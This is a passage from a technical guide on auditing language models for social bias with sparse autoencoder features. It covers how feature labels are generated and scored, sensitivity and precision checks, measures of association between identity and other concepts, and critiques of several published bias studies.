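Comparing a plain probe with a feature probe helps diagnose a failed search. If only the plain probe can predict the attribute, the information is present at that layer but the dictionary has lost it or scattered it across features, so the auditor should try another dictionary width or use the plain probe's direction. If neither probe can predict it, the auditor can next try a different layer or token.

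## Labelling the features and testing the labels

A search gives the auditor a list of feature numbers, most of them labelled by a language model. Each label is a guess about what the feature responds to. If the guess is wrong, the auditor can reach a false conclusion even when every later step is correct. For example, an auditor might ablate a feature labelled "transgender", see loan approvals change, and report a bias against transgender people when the feature responds to any mention of gender.

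### How a language model writes a label

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automatic labelling in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe single neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they ran the model on 50,000 texts and gave the labeller the 20 that activated a neuron most. Researchers label sparse autoencoder features in much the same way:

1. Run the model and its sparse autoencoder on a large sample of text, and record the feature's strength on every token.
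2. Cut out short excerpts around tokens where the feature is active, and mark those tokens.
3. Show the excerpts to a language model, the labeller, and ask for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, along with excerpts the labeller never saw, and measure how well it predicts where the feature is active.

The choice of excerpts in step 2 strongly affects the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found in 2024 that labels based only on the strongest activations were too narrow, and that excerpts sampled evenly from strong and weak activations gave better labels. Suppose an HIV feature is most active on news about celebrities with HIV and less active on clinic leaflets. A labeller who saw only the top 20 excerpts would probably write "celebrities with HIV".

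A feature's label can only cover concepts that appear in the texts used to write it, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods. Neuronpedia's entries for Gemma and Llama features use general collections of text, so an auditor of hospital notes may need to relabel the features using those notes.

Different labelling models can also produce different labels from the same instructions. On Neuronpedia's page for *oai_token-act-pair*, an adaptation of OpenAI's method, GPT-4o mini labels feature 3553 in Gemma-2B "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o labels it "names of places or locations". A newer Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labeller 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten words the feature promotes most, with few instructions.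 Its recent labels include the single letter "M" and a long passage of the labeller's unfinished reasoning.

### Scoring a label

There are several ways to carry out step 4. In detection, the scorer reads the label and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each excerpt. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the right ones. The usual score for both is balanced accuracy,

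$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of excerpts with the feature active (or correctly marked), $N$ is the number of other excerpts, and $TP$ and $TN$ are how many of each the scorer gets right. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, the older and much more expensive method, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.

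A label that is too broad can still get a high score. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the label is "the word stop", and the test has 50 excerpts where the feature is active and 20 random ones where it is not. The scorer will get the 50 right, and probably the 20 as well, because random text seldom contains "stop". The balanced accuracy is then 1.0. If the 20 had contained "stop" in other contexts, the scorer would have got them all wrong, and the balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

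Testing a feature's label against random text is a serious weakness in a bias audit. The label "references to Muslims" could score almost perfectly on such a test even if the feature responds to Muslims only in news about terrorism. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, which uses excerpts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. It also has two language models write labels and test each other's.

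In another test, called generation, a model writes new texts from the label alone and the auditor counts how many activate the feature. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of labels failed this test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions. None of the texts written from it activated the feature, because the feature responded specifically to the Dart programming language. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature in Qwen3-4B whose label was about negative contractions ending in "n't", but which was active on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't".

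### What labels cost and how good they are

Most of this is cheap at EleutherAI's prices from July 2024. The scoring rows below are for a single prompt with five test excerpts per feature.

| Task, per million features | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

At the higher price, labelling 100 features and scoring each on 100 excerpts would have cost about $5. Labelling an entire catalogue costs far more, and many entries remain incomplete. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important features in the Gemma Scope 2 entries on Neuronpedia. Three had no example texts, and one of those also had no label. The fourth had both, but its examples showed spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly fit the label.

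Scores have risen a good deal since 2023, when only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled reached a simulation score of 0.8. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the language models that score Neuronpedia's labels by fuzzing reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.838 on 500 random features in GPT-2 small. However, the wrongly marked excerpts had more marks than the correct ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. Chen also tested a rule that ignored the label and the text and only counted marks. Given the number of marks in the wrong excerpts, this rule scored 0.969.

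The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the difference, the score of the one stored scorer that could be rerun, a Llama model, hardly changed. But if a rule can pass a test without reading the label, even a high score on that test gives little reason to trust the label. An auditor can check for this by also scoring each feature with another feature's label. In one such comparison, a scorer's predictions correlated with the true strengths at 0.331 when it read the right labels and at 0.013 when it read shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels.

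Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of excerpts, the labeller and the wording of the label. Together these choices affected scores more than the design of the dictionary did. Under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on one random sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Detection was the most stable method. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and its scores shifted even when the researchers paraphrased the label. Published scores are therefore a poor way to choose among, for example, five HIV features found in a search.

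Features look less well explained under human review than their average scores suggest. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose the features in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary, using labels from three language models. Each researcher gave a final verdict on only about 100 of the 16,384 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts, not very accurately, to the others. By this rough estimate, between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the rest, in the researchers' view, were active on texts with no common pattern, so a better labeller wouldn't have helped. When Kim and colleagues used a rule based on scores alone, it passed 58% of the features that a careful review had found to have no pattern.

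One of the three researchers read the labellers' descriptions before the example texts and later had to reverse three verdicts. The other two formed their own idea from the examples first and did not have this problem. Auditors should cover the label until they have written down a guess.

### Labels from the words a feature promotes

Excerpts show when a feature is active, but not what it does to the output. A label can also come from the words the feature promotes, which requires no text sample. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction that the model uses to score it as the next word. Apart from a rescaling step, the feature's direct effect on all these scores is

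$$\ell_i = W_U\, W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}$$

where $W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}$ is the feature's direction and each row of $W_U$ is the direction for one token. The tokens with the highest values are the "positive logits" in a Neuronpedia entry.

Some features make sense only when the labeller looks at the words they promote. EleutherAI describes one in a Pythia model, from a set involved in guessing people's occupations from their biographies. It was active on punctuation and words such as prepositions, and the labeller could find no pattern in them. But the words it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". An auditor looking for gender bias would want to find that feature, but would have missed it if the label had been based on excerpts alone.

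Many features, however, have no clear list of promoted words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted the features whose top promoted tokens formed a coherent group. The share was about a quarter in two Gemma-2 models, though it depends on the chosen cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from nearly zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. In at least 88% of pairs, ablating a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top token more than ablating a comparable feature did. An incoherent list means only that this method can't label the feature, and even a coherent list misses effects that pass through later layers.

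### Reading Neuronpedia entries

The Neuronpedia entry for an AIDS feature in GPT-2 small shows how much an auditor can learn from the individual fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 23371 | the feature's number in a dictionary of 24,576 |
| Hook point | blocks.0.hook_resid_pre | the feature reads activations before the model's first layer |
| Dataset | OpenWebText, 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens | the sample text behind the entry |
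| Explanation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | "terms related to the medical condition AIDS and the name 'Osama bin Laden'" | one labeller's guess |
| Explanation, GPT-4o mini | "mentions of AIDS and related topics" | another labeller's guess |
| Positive logits | AIDS 3.77, HIV 1.53, leukemia 1.48, Ebola 1.42 | the words the feature promotes most |
| Activation density | 0.017% | active on about one token in 5,900 |

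The mention of Osama bin Laden probably doesn't mean that GPT-2 small links AIDS with terrorism. The feature's hook point is before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. The feature's strength therefore depends only on the current token and its position, so it can't detect that a text is about terrorism. It could still be active on the tokens of the name itself, perhaps through interference, but all ten promoted words relate to diseases and none is a name. More likely, an excerpt happened to contain the name and GPT-3.5 Turbo put it in the label.

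According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, users can test every feature on their own text. An auditor can therefore type in a particular name and see within a minute whether a feature becomes active.

The Neuronpedia entry for feature 110372 in Gemma-2-9B-IT has two labels that differ in scope. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to transgender individuals and related issues", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "gender and sex identity". The two models labelled the feature from different evidence. Gemini's method includes the words the feature promotes, here "transgender", "trans" and several forms of "gender", which may have led it to a wider label. The difference matters in an audit because an auditor would learn little about how the model treats transgender people by ablating a feature for gender in general. Checking whether the feature activates on sentences about the gender pay gap or a cisgender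 woman's medical history would show which label is closer.

The bipolar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to judge. GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to bipolar disorder and its relationship with creativity", and its Neuronpedia entry gives a density of 0.002%. The entry's sample has about 3.1 million tokens (24,576 × 128). If the density comes from that sample, the feature was active on only about 63 of them. A few articles about artists with bipolar disorder could supply most of those tokens, and the label would then describe the articles rather than the feature in general. The words the feature promotes don't help, since they include "Ant", "ham" and "Hamilton", all with tiny values. The auditor can test the label by comparing the feature's activation on sentences about lithium doses or hospital admissions, sentences about creative people with no diagnosis, and sentences that combine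 bipolar disorder and creativity.

GPT-4o mini also tends to add vague endings to its labels. It added "and related issues" and "related societal attitudes" to labels for the transgender features, and "and their experiences" to the label for a disability feature. These phrases probably reflect the labeller's style. In May 2025 Neuronpedia introduced *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a method that shows the labeller the promoted words and instructs it to leave out wording such as "phrases related to".

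Labels can leave out associations as well as add them. GPT-4o mini's label for the disability feature, number 39251 at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, refers to "individuals with intellectual disabilities", but the Neuronpedia entry also lists "homelessness" and "Clubhouse" among the promoted words, with values almost as high as those for "disability" and "autism". "Clubhouse" may appear because it is also a name for a type of community centre for people with mental illness. "Homelessness" could reflect real housing problems or a stereotype. The feature's density is 0.140%, meaning it is active on about one token in 700. General text mentions intellectual disability far less often than that, so the feature must often be active on something else.

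A small difference in wording can change what an audit measures. One label for a schizophrenia feature on Neuronpedia is "Schizophrenia", while another describes a feature that activates on the word "schizophrenic" or its fragments. Clinicians mostly write "schizophrenia" or "a patient with schizophrenia". If the narrower label is right, the feature would miss many descriptions of patients and activate on text that calls the weather schizophrenic.

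An auditor can generally trace the source of a suspicious association between two concepts by changing one thing at a time. If the association disappears when another labeller reads the same excerpts, it probably came from the first labeller. If it disappears when the same labeller reads excerpts from a different text collection, it came from the original sample. If the feature is active on each concept when the other is absent, the feature itself combines them. That combination may still be an effect of how the dictionary was trained, so it is worth checking for it in a second dictionary before attributing it to the model.

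### Feature sensitivity

The excerpts in an entry show only where a feature is active, so they can't reveal texts on which it should have been active but was not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often such misses occur. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten that activated it.

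The label was left out of the instructions on purpose. In early trials, adding it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because labels were sometimes too general.

Most of the roughly one million features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, the researchers showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with real excerpts and unrelated texts. The judges called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for the real excerpts.

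Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary to find a feature for a rare diagnosis may therefore get one that misses more mentions of the diagnosis.

These averages are probably too high for sensitive concepts. Tian and colleagues studied only features with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and dropped those that often became inactive when they shortened the excerpts. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, and a feature for an uncommon diagnosis could easily be among them. The new texts also imitate examples that already activate the feature. A feature that responds to HIV only in English news could therefore have a sensitivity of 1.0 and still be inactive on every patient's forum post.

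### A test protocol for labels

To find out whether a feature covers everything implied by its label, such as HIV, schizophrenia or LGBTQ identity, the auditor has to write texts that the label covers and texts that fall just outside it.

| Kind of text | Examples | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mentions | "She has HIV." | The label is wrong, or the feature is unreliable |
| Paraphrases | "the virus that causes AIDS" | The feature responds to a word more than a concept |
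| Other languages and dialects | "Tiene VIH"; the same sentence in Indian English | Results hold only for some users |
| Slurs and reclaimed uses | "queer" as an insult and in "queer studies" | The feature tracks hostility or politics as well as the group |
| Clinical and casual uses | "diagnosed with schizophrenia"; "schizophrenic weather" | Counts of activations mix patients with figures of speech |
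| Near misses | "hepatitis C"; "hearing aids" | The feature is broader than its label |

The feature should be inactive on near misses and active on plain mentions, paraphrases and translations. The right result for the rows on slurs and diagnoses depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor of a content filter may want a feature that responds to insults, while someone studying medical advice would want one that ignores them. Auditors should decide which result they want for these rows before running the test.

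The promoted words sometimes hint at whether a feature works in other languages. An HIV feature on Neuronpedia promotes "VIH", the Spanish and French abbreviation, almost as strongly as "AIDS". This suggests that the feature isn't purely English, but a feature can promote a word without being active on it, so the Spanish and French sentences are still needed. Features can fail badly in another language, as the "living room" feature did in French.

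About 50 texts per row is reasonable. If the feature is active on all 50, its true failure rate on such texts could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence); with 20 texts, it could be as high as 14%. The auditor should decide in advance how strong an activation must be to count, and include texts in the deployed system's prompt format. People who speak the dialect or belong to the group should write or check the relevant texts, since a language model may produce a caricature.

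The auditor should report the results for each row separately. A feature that detects 95% of English mentions and 20% of Spanish ones has an average of 57.5%, which is far from the rate for either language. If the failures follow a pattern, the auditor can narrow the label, for example to "HIV in English text", or look for other features that detect the missed mentions.

### Why most activations can be wrong

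A feature can pass nearly all of these tests and still be wrong most of the time on ordinary text, because sensitive concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears on 1 token in 5,000. The feature catches 90% of these mentions and is wrongly active on only 0.1% of other tokens. In a million tokens the counts are roughly:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that mention the concept | 180 | 20 | 200 |
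| All other tokens | 1,000 | 998,800 | 999,800 |

Of the 1,180 activations, only 180, or about 15%, are correct. The share of activations that are correct is the feature's precision. In general it equals

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that mention the concept, $s$ the share of mentions the feature catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. With $\pi$ this small, even a precision of 50% requires a false-alarm rate below 0.02%. The 50 near misses in the protocol can't detect a rate that low, so the auditor also has to run the feature on a large amount of ordinary text and read a random sample of its activations.

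The top examples won't reveal the problem, because false alarms are often weak and the strongest 20 activations may all be correct. A detection test that uses only strong activations would then give a score near 1.0. A test that samples evenly from all 1,180 activations would give about 0.58, because a scorer using the label would recognise only 15% of the active excerpts.

Activation density is a quick check to make before any of this work. A feature can't have more correct activations than the concept has appearances, so its precision is at most the concept's frequency divided by the feature's density. Feature 7917 in Gemma-2-9B, the first transgender feature described above, has a density of 0.109%. If 1 token in 5,000 of the sample text mentioned transgender people, which seems high, at most 18% of the feature's activations could be on such mentions. Some of its other activations may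 still be reasonable, such as on "she" in a sentence about a transgender woman, which is another reason to read a sample.

Counting only stronger activations usually raises precision. If a higher threshold reduced the catch rate in the example to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.005%, there would be 160 correct activations and 50 false ones, for a precision of 76%. The auditor should choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure precision on another.

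How much precision matters depends on the use. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor already knows which prompts mention the concept. If half the tokens under study mention it, the original feature has a precision of 99.9%. But if a company used the same feature to count how often its chatbot's users mention HIV, about 85% of the activations would be false alarms.

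## Measuring which other concepts an identity feature is linked to

Once an auditor trusts a feature's label, the next step is to check which other concepts the feature is linked to, for example whether features for Islam tend to be active alongside features for violence. An auditor can count the features or texts that two concepts share, compare the directions of two features, or search the texts that activate a feature for recurring themes. These measures are quick to compute, but each can produce a link that is unrelated to how the model treats people.

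### Shared activations

A raw count of the texts in which two features are both active is misleading, because two common features will often coincide by chance. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, correct for this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. NPMI is 0 if the features appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they always appear together, and −1 if they never do. Suppose that in 10,000 comments a race feature is active in 400, an insult feature in 500, and both in 100. By chance, both would be active in 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 20 comments. The pair is therefore five times as frequent as expected, and its NPMI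 is ln 5 / −ln 0.01 = 1.61 / 4.61 = 0.35.

Jiang and colleagues ran 5,000 internet comments through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for pairs of features with high normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) but dissimilar labels. They could also drop pairs that were mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens, since these tended to be two features for the same thing. Features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion, and checking the comments with a language model mostly confirmed the links.

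The link between race and insults shows that people on that site insulted each other over race. A model without any prejudice would need both features to recognise such a comment. Llama was used only to process the comments, and the method works just as well on text that Llama would never write. In a general text collection, the same procedure linked question-and-answer features with software, because the collection includes Stack Exchange, and biography features with category labels, because it includes Wikipedia.

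Failing to find a link is also inconclusive. The dictionary had 65,536 features but only 61,521 descriptions, and the researchers suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that released it, had removed many harmful features. An auditor may therefore find no link between a group and a slur because the feature for the slur is missing.

### Similar directions

The second measure doesn't require a text sample. The auditor calculates the cosine similarity between two feature directions, or between a feature direction and the direction for a word, and compares it with the typical value for random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016.

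That baseline is too low if the auditor has searched for the best match. Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared each feature they had selected for stereotypes with every token in the vocabulary and kept the highest cosine. When they did the same with random directions, the highest cosine exceeded 0.078 only 1% of the time. A cosine of 0.07 would therefore be unremarkable as the best match in a whole vocabulary, even though it would be remarkable for a pair chosen in advance.

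The result also depends on the dictionary. In one set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, 46.9% of the selected features exceeded the threshold, compared with 8.8% in another set for the same model. The cosine barely predicted the effect of ablating a feature.

A dictionary can create a similarity that the model doesn't have. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated concepts together, because reconstructing two concepts roughly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly. In a toy test, they trained a sparse autoencoder with a single feature on two concepts. The second concept appeared only when the first did, and in only a fifth of those cases. The feature pointed mostly along the first concept, but also had a component of the second about a quarter as large. They found signs of the same effect in every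 dictionary they trained on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 features to 65,536, although it was much weaker in the wide ones.

Suppose a dictionary has a feature for Muslims but none for terrorism, and its training text often mentions the two together. The Muslim feature's direction could lean towards the word "terrorism" even if the model represents the two concepts separately. If the lean shrinks in a wider dictionary, hedging is a likely cause.

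### Five religions and violence

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, used shared features and themes to study how five models represent Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism. They chose 12 or 13 words for each religion, such as "mosque", "Quran", "hijab" and "imam" for Islam, and 12 words for violence, including "terrorist", "extremist", "bomb" and "shooting". They put each word into a short sentence of the form "This is a mosque" and stored the 20 most active features that Neuronpedia returned for that sentence.

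They then pooled the features for each religion and counted how many also appeared for the violence sentences. To compare models, they divided each religion's count $O_r$ by the average over the five religions, $\bar O$:

$$\text{index}_r = 100 \times \frac{O_r}{\bar O}$$

In Gemma-2-2B, Islam shared 45 features with violence against an average of 38.4, which gives an index of 117.

| Features shared with violence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-9B-IT (chat version) | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
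|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 37 | 17 | 24 | 35 | 11 |
| Islam | 45 | 22 | 28 | 42 | 12 |
| Judaism | 37 | 17 | 27 | 35 | 11 |
| Buddhism | 37 | 17 | 24 | 36 | 11 |
| Hinduism | 36 | 17 | 24 | 38 | 10 |
| Average | 38.4 | 18 | 25.4 | 37.2 | 11 |
| Index for Islam | 117 | 122 | 110 | 113 | 109 |

Islam ranks first in all five models, which is the best evidence in the study. But the models were all given the same 76 sentences, so a few unusual words could affect every model's results. In Llama-3.1-8B and the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, Islam leads the next religion by one feature.

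Most of the overlap between Islam and violence is not specific to Islam. In Gemma-2-9B, the other four religions each share exactly 17 features with violence, and the sentences within each religion share 16 or 17 with each other. These features probably come from the frame "This is a", since sentences about Hanukkah, a pagoda and a massacre seem to have little else in common. Simbeck and Mahran used the same frame everywhere so that its effect would be equal across groups and average out. The effect may well be equal, but it doesn't cancel in a ratio. If all 17 features come from the frame, removing them leaves Islam with five features shared with violence and the other religions with none, which raises the index for Islam from 122 to 500. The size of the index therefore means very little. The difference of five features doesn't depend on the frame, so it is the better number to report.

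One of the totals is also inconsistent with the other results. Simbeck and Mahran describe the "All Religions Combined" row as the number of unique features that the religious sentences activated in total, and they report 18 for Gemma-2-9B. But Islam alone shared 22 features with violence, so the religious sentences must have activated at least 22. The 18 may count only features that recurred in two or more religious sentences, which would be compatible with the rest of the table. Either way, it can't support their suggestion that Gemma-2-9B represents religion with an especially compact set of features.

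### Crime words in the activating texts

For their second measure, Simbeck and Mahran collected the example texts for each religion's features and searched them for 12 crime words. In Gemma-2-2B, 2.02% of about 23,200 texts for Islam contained at least one of these words, compared with 1.87% of about 23,700 for Christianity. Even if the texts were all independent, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in four. They are not, because religions that share a feature also share its example texts.

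The gap is larger in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, at 3.46% against 2.44%. The difference is about 210 texts, which could come from a modest number of features. Hinduism has the highest share in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it also has the lowest overlap with violence of any religion.

Keyword counts are also crude, because "attack" matches texts about heart attacks, "shooting" matches basketball reports and "radical" matches chemistry texts. The rates depend on where the examples come from. For GPT-2 small, 6% to 7% of the texts for every religion contain crime words, about two to four times the rate for the Gemma models. Simbeck and Mahran suggest that smaller models have noisier and more exaggerated associations. But the GPT-2 examples came from OpenWebText and the Gemma examples from the Pile, so the difference in texts could explain the whole gap.

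### Controls that would repair the design

Most of the missing controls are cheap, because Neuronpedia can process extra sentences in the same way.

| Possible cause of Islam's lead | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The words for Islam activate more features in total | Count overlaps with sport and cooking as well | Islam leads there too |
| One or two unusual words | Leave out one word at a time | The lead disappears without "burka", for example |
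| The choice of violence words | Separate "extremist" and "radical" from "gun" and "shooting", and add "crusade" and "pogrom" | The lead exists only for the first group |
| One concept counted at several layers | Count within a single layer | The lead shrinks to one feature or none |
| A quirk of one dictionary | Repeat with an independently trained one | The lead changes or disappears |

The auditor should also run the frame with neutral nouns, such as "This is a bakery", and remove every feature these sentences activate. The last row of the table matters more for rare concepts. Paulo and Belrose found that the most often active features tended to reappear in all their training runs, while the rarest tended to appear in only one.

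A stronger design would keep the whole scene constant. Tumurchuluun and colleagues did this with ambiguous stories, such as the one about the grandfather and grandson, and compared the features active on the stereotyped answer with those active on the alternative. For religion, an auditor could describe a Muslim and a Christian at an airport and ask which of them the police were looking for. Some features that differ between the two answers will only distinguish Muslims from Christians. The auditor could identify and remove those features by asking a neutral question about the same pair, such as who was wearing a coat.

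### BiasLens

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, present BiasLens, which compares whole concepts instead of counting features. To ask whether a model links doctors more closely with men or with women, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about doctors. At each layer, a classifier learns to tell them from random text, which gives a direction for "doctor".
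2. The model reads a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", while the method pushes its activations along that direction until the classifier is 99.9% confident.
3. A sparse autoencoder converts the last layer's activation, with and without the push, into features. The difference between the two, after rescaling, is the concept vector $C$.
4. The same steps give vectors for "male" and "female", and the bias score is

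$$S = \left|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\right|$$

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with four existing tests of bias in model outputs, using three models. They report strong agreement, but only the best rank correlations are above 0.85, and each correlation is based on just six concepts.

| Correlation of BiasLens with | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
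|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 (a measure of accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

With six items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Five of the twelve correlations do, and one of those is negative. The output tests also give conflicting results. In Llama-3.1-8B, group fairness and equal opportunity correlate at −0.94, so no method could match both.

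These tests also measured how well the models classified the sentiment of restaurant and film reviews that mentioned topics such as food or service, which are far from identity. For gender and occupation, BiasLens correlated at 0.42 to 0.79 with SEAT, which also measures associations inside the model, but at only 0.15 to 0.49 with a test based on the probability the model assigns to gendered sentences.

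BiasLens needs no labelled test set, and Gao and colleagues estimate that it is about 50 times faster than building and running one. When they used it to look for medical biases in Gemma-2-2B, the highest scores included 0.117 for pain (male against female) and 0.113 for surgery (public against private insurance). The formula takes an absolute value, so a score doesn't show which group is closer to the concept. To judge whether 0.11 is large, an auditor would need scores for concepts with no plausible connection, such as surgery and handedness.

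The BiasLens score for pain, comparing white and Black patients, was 0.0008. This does not show that the model gives both groups the same pain relief, because BiasLens does not test how the model treats patients.

### Tracing an association to the training text

Auditors rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can't check where an association came from. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, avoided this problem by training a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers and tested the features with 665 short prompts that they had labelled with 11 concepts, such as male, female, marriage, wealth and love.

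For each feature and concept, they compared how often the feature was active with and without the concept:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{no concept})$$

They kept pairs with a positive $\Delta P$ and, for each feature, ranked the concepts by how well the feature identified their prompts. The top concept became the feature's main association, and the second-ranked concept became its second association if it also scored well. They counted two concepts as linked if both were associated with the same features.

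Across the layers, 121 features had "female" as their main concept and 74 had "male". In the last layer, marriage had strong links to society and wealth and a weak one to love. Mahran and Simbeck argue that this matches the novels, where characters often marry for security, citing literary scholarship and scenes from *Middlemarch* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They didn't count how often the novels mention marriage together with money or with love, which would test the claim directly and would be easy with only 7.6 million tokens of text.

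The prompts could also have produced some of the links. "His wife" carries the labels male, female and marriage, so a feature that responds only to "wife" will seem to connect all three. Love and marriage might have a weak link because few prompts carried both labels. An auditor using this method should compare the links with those the labels alone would produce, or use prompts that carry one label each.

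The evidence is weak for another of their conclusions, that the model represents men as a separate category and women mainly through their relations to other things. The clearest single feature was for "male", but the share of features with no second concept was about 8% for both men (6 of 74) and women (10 of 121).

### Rare risk factors in suicide-risk classifiers

Some models may be biased because they lack a link they should have. A suicide-risk classifier might recognise hopelessness but miss distress about immigration or racism, which are rarer in its training data. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined this with two versions of ALBERT, a small language model. They trained one on Reddit posts from people with different levels of suicide risk, and the other on some of those posts plus posts written by ChatGPT about a wider range of topics.

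For each topic, they averaged the feature strengths over posts about it and over unrelated Reddit posts, then measured the distance between the two averages:

$$d = 1 - \cos(\mu_{\text{topic}}, \mu_{\text{other}})$$

| Topic | Original training data | With added posts |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
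| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The original classifier represented posts about immigration almost the same way as posts on no particular topic. After the added training, the distance from posts on no particular topic grew for 11 of the 13 topics.

However, the comparison is confounded because the topic posts were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. A model trained on ChatGPT's writing could have learned to recognise its style, which would increase the distance for nearly every topic. To separate style from topic, the researchers could compare synthetic posts about immigration with synthetic posts about gardening, or use real posts for both.

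Even a real increase would show only that the classifier distinguishes these posts from ordinary ones. It might still rate them as low risk. Ghanadian and colleagues point out that the distance doesn't establish any effect on predictions. To find out whether immigrants are worse off, an auditor would have to compare how often each version misses at-risk people who write about immigration.

### Stereotype, fact or sample

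If a feature for gay men is often active alongside one for HIV, the overlap alone may not show whether the model is biased. The overlap could be the same in a model that has learned that gay men have higher rates of HIV in many countries, in one that treats every gay patient as having HIV, and in a harmless one whose features the auditor measured on a collection full of articles about AIDS activism.

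A link can be far stronger or weaker than official statistics would suggest without anyone being prejudiced, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. When Simbeck and Mahran counted place names in their activating texts, Europe and North America came up most often overall, even though three of the five religions have most of their followers in Asia. The count was rough, since "Georgia" is on the lists for both Europe and Asia and is also a US state.

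An auditor can test whether a link comes from the choice of texts by repeating the measurement on different ones. If the link between gay men and HIV persists in novels, clinic leaflets and sports news, it is unlikely to come from any one collection. To tell whether the link reflects knowledge or a stereotype, the auditor needs to test the model's output, for example by checking whether it mentions HIV when a gay patient has a broken wrist.

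If a strong association remains after the controls, such as a race feature also activating on the word "cocaine", an auditor can still use it to decide which prompts to write and which features to ablate.

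## Testing whether a feature changes the output

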